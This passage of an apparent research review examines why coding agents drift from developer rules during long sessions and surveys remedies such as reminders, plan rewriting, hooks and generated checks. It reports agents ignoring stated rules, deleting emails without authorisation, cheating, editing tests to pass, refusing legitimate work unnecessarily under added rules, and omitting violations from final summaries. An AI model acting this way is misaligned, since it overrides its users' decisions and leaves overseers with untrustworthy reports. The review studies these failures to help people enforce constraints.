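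These experiments concern mistakes, but a file that breaks the httpx rule may work perfectly. Gamage's data on formatting rules are closer to the httpx case. Without the extra tools, Nemotron Super 120B included a required incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5, 97% at turn 20 and 100% at turn 25. If the rules had generally weakened, compliance with this one should have fallen too. The model more likely copied the number from its own earlier messages.

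Gamage acknowledges that copying may help models keep meeting such requirements but thinks dilution is the main reason prohibitions fail. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because a model that broke a rule at turn 10 still had its rule-breaking message in its context at turn 16.

In coding, imitation is very strong when no rule opposes it, but Zhu and colleagues' agents nearly always abandoned the existing pattern when given a written rule against it. Imitation alone is therefore probably not enough to override a clear instruction, though it might be when the instruction is already losing influence.

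McMillan found that after agents first left out the comment, they still added it to 55% of later functions. This shows that a single lapse doesn't make an agent abandon the rule, but it is weak evidence of whether the lapse made others more likely. Compliance before the first omission is 100% by definition, so an agent with a constant 55% compliance rate would show the same drop.

### Rules that summaries leave out

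If compaction removes the rule, the model no longer has an instruction to override. In the log-odds model, s falls to zero and the default returns in full. With a 99% default, the chance that the agent uses `requests` would jump from 40% to 99% from one file to the next.

Wang and colleagues tested how much compliance depends on having the rule in the context. After compacting long tool-use sessions into summaries, they asked a model to choose between two actions, only one of which followed the rule. The model chose the compliant action in 54.4% of cases, and in 98.4% when they put the rule back after the summary. Most of the failures after compaction therefore seem to happen because the rule is missing from the context.

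Putting the rule back was less effective in the email experiment, where sessions with unauthorised deletions fell only from 30 in 100 to 13. In one published example, the summary omitted the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional emails. A summary that misstates the goal can evidently do harm even when the user repeats the constraint.

Models differ a lot in how many rules their summaries leave out. Salle and colleagues asked models for summaries that kept any constraints that should persist, then checked those summaries for three rules about cheating. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of the three, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51. The losses accumulate because each summary builds on the previous one and nothing restores an omitted rule.

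Whether a summary keeps an instruction also depends on the type of instruction. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary kept 81% of users' constraints. It lost only 6.2% of those describing a feature to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue the task, which often doesn't include the rules for doing it properly. After compaction, an agent can find httpx in its files, but the files won't show that the developer ruled out every other library.

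Agents sometimes break rules that are still in their context. Salle and colleagues found that the cheating in their experiments started before the first compaction. They point out that breaking a rule may even cause an agent to lose it, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary.

Handing work to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model with its own context, could cause the same problem. The main agent typically writes the sub-agent's task description. If that description asks for a download script without mentioning httpx, and the rule isn't in a file the sub-agent loads, the sub-agent will probably use its default. This could happen early in a session, long before the context is full. How often this happens is unclear, and Salle and colleagues left sub-agents for future work.

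### Training that rewards passing tests

Developers train coding models partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding solutions that pass automatic tests. Unless the tests check which library the code uses, a working solution that uses `requests` earns the same reward as one that uses `httpx`.

Such training can even teach a model to break a constraint. Suppose a training task asks for httpx, but solutions that use requests pass 95% of the time and solutions that use httpx pass 90%, because the model sometimes gets httpx's redirect handling wrong. The average rewards then differ by 0.05. If the training has the same kind of penalty as preference training, the earlier formula applies, and the optimum multiplies the odds of using requests by e^(0.05/β), or about 12 when β is 0.02. The model would learn to break the rule because doing so works slightly more often. Subtracting 0.1 from the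 reward whenever a solution uses the wrong library would reverse the effect and favour httpx by the same factor.

Evidence that this happens in commercial models is indirect, since companies rarely publish the details of their rewards. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) cites several studies in which stronger reasoning did not guarantee compliance with constraints such as format or length. It notes that this work mainly documented the problem in evaluations, which leaves the role of training uncertain.

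Somewhat better evidence comes from the opposite case, in which developers reward models for satisfying checkable constraints. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined publicly released models trained this way. After the training, the models satisfied more constraints, but the quality of their answers, which the reward did not measure, fell. Rewarding only test results could plausibly harm compliance in the same way, but Yoon and colleagues did not study coding agents.

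Models may also have had less practice at following constraints than at solving tasks. *VerIF* (June 2025) described reinforcement learning for instruction following as underexplored, though that may have changed for the newest models.

If this explanation is right, agents should break constraints mainly when following them makes the tests harder to pass. The constraint decay study by Dente and colleagues counts against a strong version of this explanation, because its agents mostly kept to the required database and architecture even though their code passed far fewer tests as a result. The explanation better fits rules that no test normally covers, such as adding an audit comment or running a required check. Even there, it explains generally low compliance but not why compliance would fall during a session.

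### Which explanations fit the decline?

McMillan's results are the best available test. The sessions in that experiment were short, so compaction is very unlikely to be responsible, and the agents clearly knew how to write the comment, which rules out inability. Rewards and habit may explain why omitting the comment was easier, but neither predicts that compliance will fall.

Dilution could make agents include the comment less often, but it probably doesn't explain this fall by itself. Where agents left the comment out, the median first omission was at the fourth function, which seems early for the rule's influence to have faded. Dilution also doesn't easily explain why late functions lacked the comment in component files but had it in page and layout files.

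Imitation explains that difference more naturally. Zhu and colleagues found that agents copied the code for the data they were working on and mostly ignored code for other data. If agents likewise copy existing component files when they write new components, and existing page files when they write new pages, a few early omissions could spread through one group of files without affecting the other. This would also explain why compliance declined steeply in some tasks and not in others. However, compliance in the login task's component files fell and then mostly recovered. If imitation were the only cause, the omissions in the middle should have led to more at the end.

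The best guess is that the default determines what the agent does when it lapses, while imitation and the kind of function it is writing determine when lapses cluster. McMillan didn't vary either one independently, so this remains untested. The experiments below would distinguish between the explanations.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of habit | Apply the same rule wording to weak and strong defaults | Lapses increase with the strength of the default |
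| Missing knowledge | Add documentation for the required library | Documentation helps more than mentioning the library's name |
| Dilution | Add unrelated text before the agent writes any code | Lapses increase with the length of the text |
| Imitation | Rewrite earlier files to contain more or fewer lapses, at the same length | New lapses increase with the number of earlier ones |
| Compaction or hand-off | Use the same summary or task description with and without the rule | Lapses mostly disappear when the rule is present |
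| Training rewards | Train two copies of a model, one with a penalty for breaking constraints | The copy without the penalty lapses more, especially when the rule makes tests harder to pass |

Strong defaults would be easier to measure with open models, because researchers can read the token probabilities directly. If they only count outputs, they need hundreds of runs to tell a 99% default from a 99.9% one. Researchers also need to vary the content of the unrelated text, because Gamage found that some tool descriptions caused many more lapses than others of similar length.

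In all these experiments, researchers should request the same function at different points in different sessions. Otherwise, compliance might fall only because agents tend to write small helper functions last.

Rewriting the earlier files is probably the most useful place to start. It needs no access to a model's training, and Sinha and colleagues have shown that it works for arithmetic. Gamage proposes a similar test, in which a model late in a long conversation receives a history with no violations. If compliance returned to its early level, the violations in the original history would be the likely cause of the decline. If it stayed low, the length of the context or the type of work would be a more likely cause.

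## Do reminders, better-written rules or further training help?

Reminders, better-written rules and further training all seem to help somewhat, but no published experiment appears to show that any of them stops compliance from falling during a long coding session. The best results come from tools that bring up a rule at the step where it applies and then check whether the agent followed it. Repeating the rules at intervals is the most obvious remedy for this decline, but people recommend it far more often than they test it.

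### Repeating the rule

A reminder repeats a rule near the end of the prompt, just before the agent's next action. It should help if a long context has weakened the rule's effect or if compaction has removed the rule.

The harness could insert a reminder at every step, at fixed intervals, before each edit or after compaction. The evidence is strongest for reminders after compaction, where Wang and colleagues restored nearly full compliance in one test by putting the rule back. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3, and writes that this restores compliance, but none of the experiment's three conditions repeated a rule.

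The suggested intervals also seem too long. Gamage derived them from the turn when compliance with the bullet-point ban falls to 50%, so each reminder would arrive when the model was already breaking the rule about half the time. With the extra tools loaded, Qwen 3.5 followed the ban in 10% of reports at turn 5, three turns after reading it. In *SEQUOR*, compliance fell faster after the researchers reset the constraints than it had before, so reminders might need to become more frequent as a session goes on.

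Repeating one short rule adds few tokens, but repeating a whole instruction file adds many. The median set of instructions in Zarzycki's census is roughly 1,100 tokens long. Inserting it at each of 200 steps would add about 220,000 tokens, because the earlier copies stay in the prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes an open-source harness, OpenDev, that uses fewer tokens by inserting short reminders when particular events occur in a session. Bui presents this as a lesson from building the tool, not as the result of an experiment.

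*OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compared runs with and without reminders, using Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, in Claude Code. After each step, a system examined the output and decided whether to add a reminder that applied only to the next action. One reminder stopped the agent from extending a fix to other code without evidence that the code was faulty. The reminders raised the average share of tasks solved on three benchmarks from 36.6% to 39.2%.

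The gain is modest, probably because the model acted on only 45.8% of the reminders. An agent that ignores a rule may also ignore a reminder of it. These reminders also responded to specific mistakes, so they gave the model more information than a repeated rule would. Simply repeating the rule might therefore help less.

More reminders aren't necessarily better. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) tested a separate memory agent that decides when to remind the main agent of something it has stopped using. On a benchmark of customer-service conversations, these selective reminders worked better on average than reminding the main agent at every step or showing it the whole memory each time. Coding may differ, but the result is a reason to test selective reminders before filling the context with rules.

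### Shorter sessions

Starting a new session reloads the instruction file and clears everything else from the context. Gamage suggests ending a session once it reaches the length at which compliance becomes unreliable, which was about 15,000 tokens for Mistral Large 3. A limit that short would be impractical for most coding work, since reading a few large files could reach it.

McMillan's results allow a rough estimate of what a less drastic split would achieve. Suppose an agent writes 20 functions, starts at 85% compliance, and the odds of compliance fall by 5.6% with each function. It would break the rule about 4.8 times on average in one session, compared with 3.3 times if the work were split into four sessions of five functions each. The split would prevent fewer than a third of the lapses, because most come from the 15% failure rate at the start.

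Even this assumes that a new session fully restores compliance. If agents lapse because they copy earlier lapses, an agent in a new session may copy them again from the files on disk. The agent also has to use tokens to reread the project, and it loses any rule the developer typed only into the chat. No published experiment appears to compare the same work done in one long session and in several short ones.

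### Prohibitions or positive instructions?

The developer could write "use httpx" or "do not import requests". *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends prohibitions like the second, but its evidence is weak and mostly concerns a different question.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, a file of 18 rules and asked it to fix 35 bugs in real Python projects. They then removed one rule at a time and measured how many bugs it fixed. Three rules, all prohibitions, lowered the success rate by more than 5 percentage points when removed. The largest drop, 20 points, came from removing "Do not refactor unrelated code." The success rate rose by more than 5 points when the researchers removed any one of four positive instructions, such as following the existing code style. The remaining 11 rules made little difference.

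With 35 bugs, a change of more than 5 points can mean as few as two bugs. The pattern loses statistical significance if the threshold is 7 points, and a test with no threshold gives a p-value of about 0.13. The results also changed when Zhang and colleagues tested each rule alone on 17 bugs the agent could usually fix. The ban on new dependencies, which had been one of the three helpful prohibitions, tied for the most harmful rule, and the agent failed on four of the 17 bugs under it. The researchers call their evidence suggestive.

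More importantly for the httpx case, the experiment measured whether the agent fixed the bug, not whether it followed the rule. Even a prohibition that the agent sometimes broke could improve the code by keeping the agent focused. Gamage's compliance data weakly suggest that prohibitions work less well than requirements, since the ban on bullet points was followed less reliably than most of the requirements, but those were different rules, not two wordings of the same one.

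Zhang and colleagues also report that a file of randomly chosen rules and a carefully written one each raised the success rate from 50.0% to 63.8%. This improvement may be mostly noise. In a second experiment on the same 58 bugs, the agent fixed 60.3% without any rules and 59–67% with up to 50 rules. Their main significance test treats seven improvements over the same baseline as independent, but a baseline that was low by chance could have produced all seven.

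Wording can matter. Xu and Wu reversed most of their agents' choices with one sentence about which source takes precedence, but McMillan detected no effect from the length or layout of the file. For a library rule, "use httpx, not requests" seems sensible because it names both the replacement and the default and adds only a few words.

Giving a reason for a rule might also help. "The project should have only one library for web requests" makes it clearer that the rule covers a download script. But this is another common-sense recommendation that hasn't been tested in a controlled experiment. McMillan's instruction file always included a reason for the comment, so that experiment can't show whether the reason made a difference.

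### Naming a tool in the instruction file

Agents use a tool much more often when the instruction file names it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 438 Python tasks, 138 of which came from projects whose developers had written instruction files. Agents ran uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For project-specific tools, the averages were 2.5 when mentioned and fewer than 0.05 when not.

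Some of this difference may arise because projects that mention uv are already set up for it. The figures also count how often agents used uv without counting the times they should have, so an agent that ran it twice and then went back to pip, the older default, would still raise the average. The result is good evidence that naming a tool can overcome a default, but it doesn't show how reliably.

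The files raised the cost of a task by about 20%, because agents ran more tests, read more files and usually reasoned for longer. Developer-written files raised success rates by 2.4 percentage points, while model-generated files lowered them by 0.5 points on one benchmark and 2 on the other. None of these changes in success rate was statistically distinguishable from zero.

This is a reason to remove general descriptions of the project, which didn't help agents find the relevant files any sooner. It doesn't justify removing the httpx rule, because the developer wrote that rule to keep a second library out of the project, not to fix more bugs. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise recommend keeping only specific instructions that the agent can't get from the rest of the project. The effect of extra rules can also vary widely between agents. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, the rules file that lowered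 Codex's test score by a third changed the other three agents' scores by less than 2.5 points.

### What a memory system adds

Developers often correct an agent in the chat but never add the correction to a file. Memory systems store these corrections and retrieve the ones that seem relevant in later sessions, when the model would otherwise not see them.

*TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using one such system, Mem0, still violated 57.5% of the preferences that applied. In 32 long transcripts of one developer's work with coding agents, the researchers found 142 cases where an agent had gone against a correction. From these they built 19 test tasks with 29 checks, and removed the relevant preference from each prompt. The table shows average compliance across six models.

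| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules, plus checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

The memory system lowered the violation rate by about 11 percentage points compared with no rules, while a plain list of rules lowered it by 23. The violation rates are probably higher than in ordinary work, because Zhou and colleagues chose preferences that agents had repeatedly ignored. All the preferences came from one person.

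Agents broke 45% of the preferences even when given every rule. Better retrieval can't fix two of the problems behind these failures. Sometimes the agent acknowledged the rule or repeated it in its plan but then didn't follow it, and sometimes it treated the preference as less important than finishing the task.

The researchers' own system, TellOnce, rewrites each correction as a rule with a stated scope and exceptions, then, where possible, prepares a check for it. They tested it with simulated users, who corrected the agent during a learning period and then stopped. The table shows the share of responses with at least one violation on ClawArena, a benchmark of tasks in which information changes over time.

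| Model | No memory | Mem0 | All TellOnce rules as text | Relevant rules as text | Relevant rules with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 83.1% | 54.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 93.0% | 58.7% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 96.1% | 86.3% | 84.7% | 68.8% |

The two GPT models gained most from replacing stored conversations with explicit rules, before any checking. A developer can get much of that benefit without a memory system by writing the correction into the instruction file as a clear rule. Haiku gained much less from the rules alone, so the benefit depends on the model.

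### Loading only the relevant rules

Giving the agent only the rules relevant to each task, in case irrelevant ones distract it, seems to have a small effect. This reduced violations by 2 to 5 percentage points in the table above and made no clear difference in the test built from real transcripts. Neither test used a very long list, and selection might matter more with hundreds of rules.

In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) report a much larger improvement from a system that loads rules selectively, but the selection may not have caused it. They extracted 15 rules from 461 records of coding agents going wrong. Each rule states when it applies, what not to do, any exceptions and what to do instead. For example, if a test exposes a bug, the agent must fix the code rather than change the test to make it pass, unless the user asked it to change the test. Before acting, the agent identifies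 the type of action and loads the matching rules.

Dai and Wang ran Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 on 100 tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Every task contained a planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file.

| Share of runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did something abnormal | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Agent handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
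| Agent completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Agent refused or skipped legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Agent did everything right | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules added only 2.5% to the cost of a run, so their main drawback is the unnecessary refusals. These would matter more in ordinary work, where few tasks contain a trap and the rules would have less to prevent. The three human reviewers could see which runs had the rules, and this may have influenced their judgements.

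The experiment never gave the agent all 15 rules at once, so it can't show whether selective loading helped. It also can't show that prohibitions work better than positive instructions, because each rule contains both. Dai and Wang cite the study by Zhang and colleagues as showing that prohibitions "consistently outperform" guidance, which is a stronger claim than that study supports.

### Writing rules into the plan

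Many agents write a plan before they edit anything. In the httpx case, the plan might include the step "write the nightly download script" without mentioning a library. *ZORO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that rewrites the plan so that each step lists the rules that apply to it. This is meant to help when the agent has read a rule but fails to connect it with what it is doing.

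ZORO can also require the agent to run a command that submits evidence that it followed each rule, such as the relevant code or a test, before the tool marks the step as complete. The tool's reply includes the agent's next instruction, so it also works as a reminder at each step.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 build nine features in two web applications, using the open-source harness Cline. They ran each task once under four conditions. A rule counted as broken if the agent violated it at any point during the session.

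| Condition | Rules followed | Required features completed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in AGENTS.md only | 51% | 64% |
| Agent also marks each step as complete | 55% | 65% |
| Rules also written into the plan | 68% | 61% |
| Agent must also prove that it followed them | 80% | 77% |

Writing rules into the plan and requiring proof each produced a statistically significant improvement. The differences in completed features could be due to chance. The full system used about four times as many tokens as ordinary coding, which is a lot for a rule about imports but may be reasonable for one about customer data.

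Nine tasks is a small sample, and the two people who scored the sessions read the chat logs, which probably revealed whether the agent was using ZORO. Still, they agreed almost perfectly on which rules the agent had followed. The tasks were substantial, at 500 to 5,000 lines of code each, but each rule got only one score for the whole session, so the results can't show whether ZORO slows a decline in rule-following as a session goes on.

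The gain was largest for rules about process, such as running a database migration after changing how data is stored. Compliance with these rose from 35% to 87%, while compliance with rules about the code itself rose from 59% to 75%. Ma and colleagues note that an agent can often infer a coding convention from existing files, but those files don't show which process to follow. This fits the evidence that agents imitate nearby code, and it suggests reserving the resource-intensive treatment for process rules.

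Many of the remaining failures came from the rules themselves, which agents followed literally in ways the developer hadn't intended. In a separate study, twelve developers used ZORO for two tasks each and could rewrite rules in between. They reused 56 rules, 13 of which had failed in the first task. After the developers rewrote those 13, the agent applied 12 correctly in the second task. This suggests that rewriting rules helps, but the second task was different, and rules that had just failed would probably have done somewhat better the second time even if unchanged.

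### Training models to follow constraints

Reminders and plans use tokens in every session. Training could instead make the model more responsive to instructions, or weaken the default that competes with them, without adding tokens to each session. Luo and colleagues, for example, trained a model to behave as if it had received their reminders.

The researchers first used ordinary training by example, on 8,000 successful coding runs and then on 2,000 examples of following reminders. In the final stage, the model attempted new tasks without reminders. They trained it to repeat its successful attempts. When it failed, they wrote reminders based on the error and gave them to a second copy of the model, called the teacher. Without redoing the task, the teacher assigned new probabilities to each token the first copy had written, and training moved the first copy's probabilities towards the teacher's.

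Training reduces the sum of p × ln(p ÷ q) over the possible tokens, where p is the model's probability and q is the teacher's. Suppose the model gives `requests` a 70% chance and `httpx` 30%, while the teacher, which has a reminder in its prompt, gives them 10% and 90%. The sum is 0.7 × ln 7 + 0.3 × ln(1/3), or about 1.03. If training lowers the model's chance of choosing `requests` to 20%, the sum falls to about 0.04, and the model has learned to make most of the change that the reminder would have produced.

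The full training raised the average share of tasks solved from 36.6% to 47.9% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 55.9% for a larger one. On 200 other tasks, the smaller model's errors in following instructions or responding to feedback fell from 446 to 222. The training stage that used examples of following reminders by itself raised the share of reminders the model acted on from 49.3% to 77.1%. After that stage, giving the model reminders while it worked increased the share of tasks solved by another 4.9 percentage points, so training and reminders can complement each other.

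It is less clear that this would help with the httpx rule, because the errors mostly involved behaviour such as ignoring a tool's output or editing more than the task required, not a user's choice of library. The reminders and the scoring used the same four categories of error, which favours the trained model. Yoon and colleagues found that rewarding a model for following constraints can also lower the quality of its answers.

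Little is known about whether the gains last through a long session. The benchmarks allowed up to 200 turns, but the totals Luo and colleagues report don't separate early errors from late ones. A model could make half as many errors overall and still get worse at the same rate as the session goes on.

Decline may not be inevitable, since one model in Gamage's experiment, Gemma 4 31B, broke a rule in only 2 of 363 runs, even after 25 turns. Gamage suggests that the model's training or design might explain this, or that the company running it reinserted the system prompt at every step. The last explanation is unlikely because the rules came from a file, not the system prompt. The difference probably comes from the model itself, but nobody has shown which part of its training or design is responsible.

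## Do automatic checks keep agents to their constraints?

Automatic checks can keep most violations of a simple rule out of finished code, because they don't rely on the model to follow the rule. But they catch violations more than they prevent them, so an agent told not to use `requests` may write `import requests` as often as before and then have to fix it. They also work only for rules that a program can test, and a badly designed check can block good work.

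### Enforcing the httpx rule in four places

The simplest automatic check is a linter. Ruff, a popular linter for Python, lets a developer ban a library by name and attach a message. Run on the download script, it would report the file, the line number and the developer's message, such as "use httpx, and turn on redirects", which is enough for an agent to rewrite the script. But if running Ruff depends on a line in AGENTS.md, the developer has only added another instruction for the agent to skip, as GPT-5.3-Codex usually did in the study of contribution rules.

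A hook doesn't depend on the agent in this way, and Anthropic recommends hooks for enforcing a project's rules. Before Claude Code writes the download script, the harness can pass the proposed text to a program that checks for an import of `requests`. If it finds one and exits with code 2, the harness cancels the write and returns the error message to the model. According to Pipeline Mag's *Claude Code Memory Reminds; Only Runtime Checks Enforce* (2026), exit code 1 does not block the action. Many programs use 1 to signal failure, so a hook that does the same could detect violations without blocking them.

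Codex hooks can also deny a file edit or a shell command before it runs, according to Del Puerto, a developer who builds hooks for both harnesses. But the formats differ, and the online guide Agentic Software Engineering points out that a team using several agents would have to maintain a version of each hook for each agent. The hook also has to cover every way an agent can write files. A hook that inspects only the editing tool would miss a file created with a shell command.

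A test can catch imports that a linter misses. A Python program can build a library's name while it runs, and a search for import statements won't find that. A test can make the `requests` library unavailable and then run the download script, so any attempt to load the library produces an error that points to the line responsible. The test covers only the code it runs, and it will fail wrongly if another library in the project needs `requests`.

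The last place is a merge check, which runs the same linter and tests on a server before anyone can add the change to the main version of the project. It applies equally to people and to every kind of agent, but the agent may have finished its session by the time the check runs. Gillen points out in *From prompt rules to failing tests* that a failed merge check blocks the change but repairs nothing unless something sends the failure back to the agent for another attempt, which Gillen calls a repair loop. A hook that runs when the agent tries to finish can provide this loop earlier by preventing the turn from ending until the check passes.

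An agent can also break the code while fixing a linter error. If it only replaces the word `requests` with `httpx`, the linter passes, but a call such as `httpx.get(url, stream=True)` fails because httpx handles streaming through a separate function. A test that downloads a real file would expose this, so combining such a test with an import rule is much safer than using either alone.

Automatic checks can greatly reduce the effect of drift, though they don't stop it. Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 5% of files early in a session and 20% late in it, and the checks lead to a correct repair in 95% of those files. The share of finished files that break the rule would rise only from 0.25% to 1%. The agent would still spend more time on repairs as the session went on.

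People sometimes use "enforcement" for measures weaker than automatic checks. DAPLab, a lab at Columbia University, argues that agents ignore conventions because the rules in their files are not binding. Most of its remedies, such as a written plan with steps to tick off and relevant rules at the top of the prompt, aren't binding either. They may help, like the reminders in the previous section, but the agent can still tick off a step it hasn't done.

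### How ContextCov turns an instruction file into checks

Writing a separate check for every rule is slow. *ContextCov* presents a tool of the same name that generates the checks from AGENTS.md, where developers already keep their rules.

The tool starts by parsing the instruction file's headings, since these often limit what a rule covers. If "Use pytest" appears in the "Testing" subsection of "Backend", a language model rewrites it as a rule about backend tests. The model then sorts the rule into one of four kinds. Claude Code writes a check, tries it on the project and revises it if the check seems to flag acceptable code. Developers can read and edit the results before using them. When they change one part of the instruction file, the tool regenerates only the checks for that part.

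The examples in the table come from the instruction file of Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, and the counts come from the twelve Python projects in the experiment.

| Kind of constraint | Example | How the tool checks it | Checks generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Never run `npm run compile` | Intercepts the command before it runs | 296 |
| Source code | Prefer `async`/`await` to `then` calls | Searches the syntax tree | 241 |
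| Architecture, from structure | Put files in `workbench/` in one of four subfolders | Examines file paths and a graph of imports | 158 |
| Architecture, from meaning | Don't use another component's storage keys | Asks a language model, which can only warn | 93 |

The tool intercepts a command by placing a small program with the same name where the shell will look first. If an agent types a forbidden command such as `npm run compile`, this stand-in runs and prints the broken rule and what to do instead. If the command is allowed, the stand-in runs the real npm. An agent can bypass the stand-in by accident. For example, `python -m pip install requests` starts Python, so a stand-in for `pip` would never run.

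The tool interprets vague rules strictly. The rule "Use pnpm" blocks npm and two other package managers everywhere in the project, even if the developer meant only one folder. "Use httpx" might block every other library for web requests. The paper defends this by arguing that a developer can correct an unnecessary block by making the rule more precise, while violations the tool misses can go unnoticed and accumulate.

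### What the experiment found

The experiment used 300 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of issues from open-source Python projects. These issues predate AGENTS.md, so a language model wrote an instruction file for each project from its documentation and settings. GPT-5.2 then tried to fix each bug in OpenCode under three conditions. In the first, it had only the rules in its prompt. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 also reviewed the code against the rules and sent comments. In the third, the agent received messages from the generated checks. Either kind of feedback could continue for up to five rounds.

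| | Rules in the prompt only | Review by a model | ContextCov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final changes with no violations | 67.0% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 52.3% | 57.3% |
| Average rounds of feedback | none | 2.85 | 1.67 |
| Median time per bug | 185 seconds | 379 seconds | 240 seconds |

The 88.3% is the share of finished changes that broke no rule, a stricter measure than the share of individual rules followed. All remaining violations concerned source code. The agent used up its five rounds in 29 of the 300 runs, so an error message doesn't always lead to a successful repair.

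The improvement from 67.0% to 88.3% is partly due to the design, because the final code was scored with the same checks the agent had used to find what to fix. The result shows that agents can usually satisfy a check when they get its output, but it is weaker evidence that they followed what the developers meant.

The checks also raised some false alarms. They flagged 5,435 possible violations in the projects' existing code, and human reviewers judged 82.8% of a sample of 384 to be real. If the same error rate applied to the agents' changes, and each failed change had only one flag, about 17 of the 99 failures in the prompt-only condition would be false alarms. Correcting for them would raise that condition's score from 67% to about 73%, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The sample can't be used to estimate how many violations the checks missed.

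The claim that review by a model made compliance worse looks unreliable. The paper reports that the generated checks found no violations in 151 of the 300 changes (50.3%) from this condition, with an average of 1.01 violations per change. It reports the same two results for a separate test in which the reviewing model scored the changes. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so the 50.3% may be the reviewer's pass rate rather than the checks'. The reviewer was much stricter than the checks and passed only 29.2% of the prompt-only changes and 30.1% of ContextCov's, so review by a model did best by that measure.

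The rise in bugs fixed is less certain than the paper suggests. With ContextCov's checks, the agent fixed 22 bugs that the prompt-only agent didn't, but missed 9 that the prompt-only agent fixed. The p-value is 0.031, but this was one of three such comparisons, and a simple correction for that raises it to about 0.09. The checks also gave the agent extra rounds to notice other mistakes, which may explain some of the rise. It seems safe to conclude that enforcing these rules didn't noticeably harm the code overall, though on the six bugs from the Pylint project, the number fixed fell from three to none.

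It isn't clear how well these results apply to the httpx rule. The instruction files described conventions the projects already had, so the agent could often comply by copying nearby code. A rule against a strong default would probably trigger more repairs. Zhou and colleagues tested something closer to that case, using preferences that agents had repeatedly ignored. Adding checks to the relevant rules clearly helped, but almost a third of the preferences were still unmet.

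### When the instructions turn out to work

In Gillen's experiment, current models were very good at following a clearly stated rule. This mostly contradicted what Gillen had set out to show, which was that agents forget written rules under pressure and that only failing checks can hold them to a constraint. The experiment covered a few hundred sessions with five models from two companies, with and without checks. A model from the previous generation, given the same instruction file, broke the rule almost every time.

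In the worked example, a small Python service for handling orders has a rule that code receiving web requests must not import the code that stores data, and must go through a middle layer instead. Gillen checks this with Import Linter, a program that reads a project's imports and reports any that break the rule. The rule is specific and easy to state, like the httpx rule, so the result fits the experiments in which agents nearly always followed a written rule over the existing code. The result is weaker evidence about rules that require judgement or that agents must apply hundreds of times.

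Gillen still recommends checks, for four reasons. The most convincing is that developers can't otherwise tell whether an agent complied. When agents broke the rule, their code still passed all the functional tests, and they mentioned no problem in their final summaries. A developer whose agent complies 98% of the time would have to read everything to find the other 2%.

Another good reason to use automatic checks is that compliance with written instructions depends on the model. A team that switches to an older or cheaper model may lose most of the benefit of the same instruction file, while an import check works the same way with any model. It also catches violations by colleagues who have never read the file.

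Gillen's point about token use is weaker for short rules. Every line of an instruction file takes up tokens in every request, whereas a check uses none until it runs. But the httpx rule is only a few words long, and the repairs needed without it could use more tokens than removing it saves. In the earlier invented example, the agent chose httpx for 5% of calls without the rule and 95% of first calls with it. If those rates stayed constant over ten files, the check would trigger about 9.5 repairs without the rule in the prompt and 0.5 with it. The real difference would probably be smaller, because the first error message would remain in the context. Gillen allows for such cases by recommending that developers move rarely needed rules out of the prompt and put a rule back if its check keeps failing.

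The remaining reason is that the rules agents break are often unwritten. Somebody has to state such a rule before a check can enforce it. Writing the check does force a developer to make the rule precise, and may reveal that the project's code already breaks it.

### Blocking tokens as the model writes

All the checks so far examine code after the model has written it. Constrained decoding acts earlier, while the model is choosing each token. A program determines which tokens could still lead to valid code and sets the probability of all others to zero. It then scales up the remaining probabilities by the same factor so that they add up to 1.

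This guarantees that the output satisfies the constraint, but it can produce code that makes no sense. *AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving PyTorch, a Python library for machine learning. The model had to complete a function that calculates the rank of a matrix. Its first choice, `matrix_rank`, no longer exists in the version in use, but its second, `linalg.matrix_rank`, would have been correct.

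| Function | Model's own probability | With constrained decoding |
|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` (forbidden) | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` (correct) | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` (unrelated) | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model writes these names in pieces. It began with `matrix` 60.46% of the time, which the constraint allowed because some valid functions start that way. After `matrix_`, the model gave `rank` a probability of 99.59%, but the constraint now ruled it out. Scaling the remaining 0.41% up to 100% gave most of the probability to `power`. The model therefore multiplied a matrix by itself, because it had already written `matrix_` when the constraint blocked `rank`.

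Removing the forbidden name from the list of complete answers would have worked much better. Dividing the other probabilities by the remaining 42.56% gives about 45% for the correct function and 0.5% for `matrix_power`. AdapTrack approximates this by backtracking. If most of the probability after `matrix` falls on forbidden continuations, it keeps that token only about 0.91% of the time and otherwise picks another start. The overall chance of starting with `matrix` falls to 0.55% (60.46% × 0.91%).

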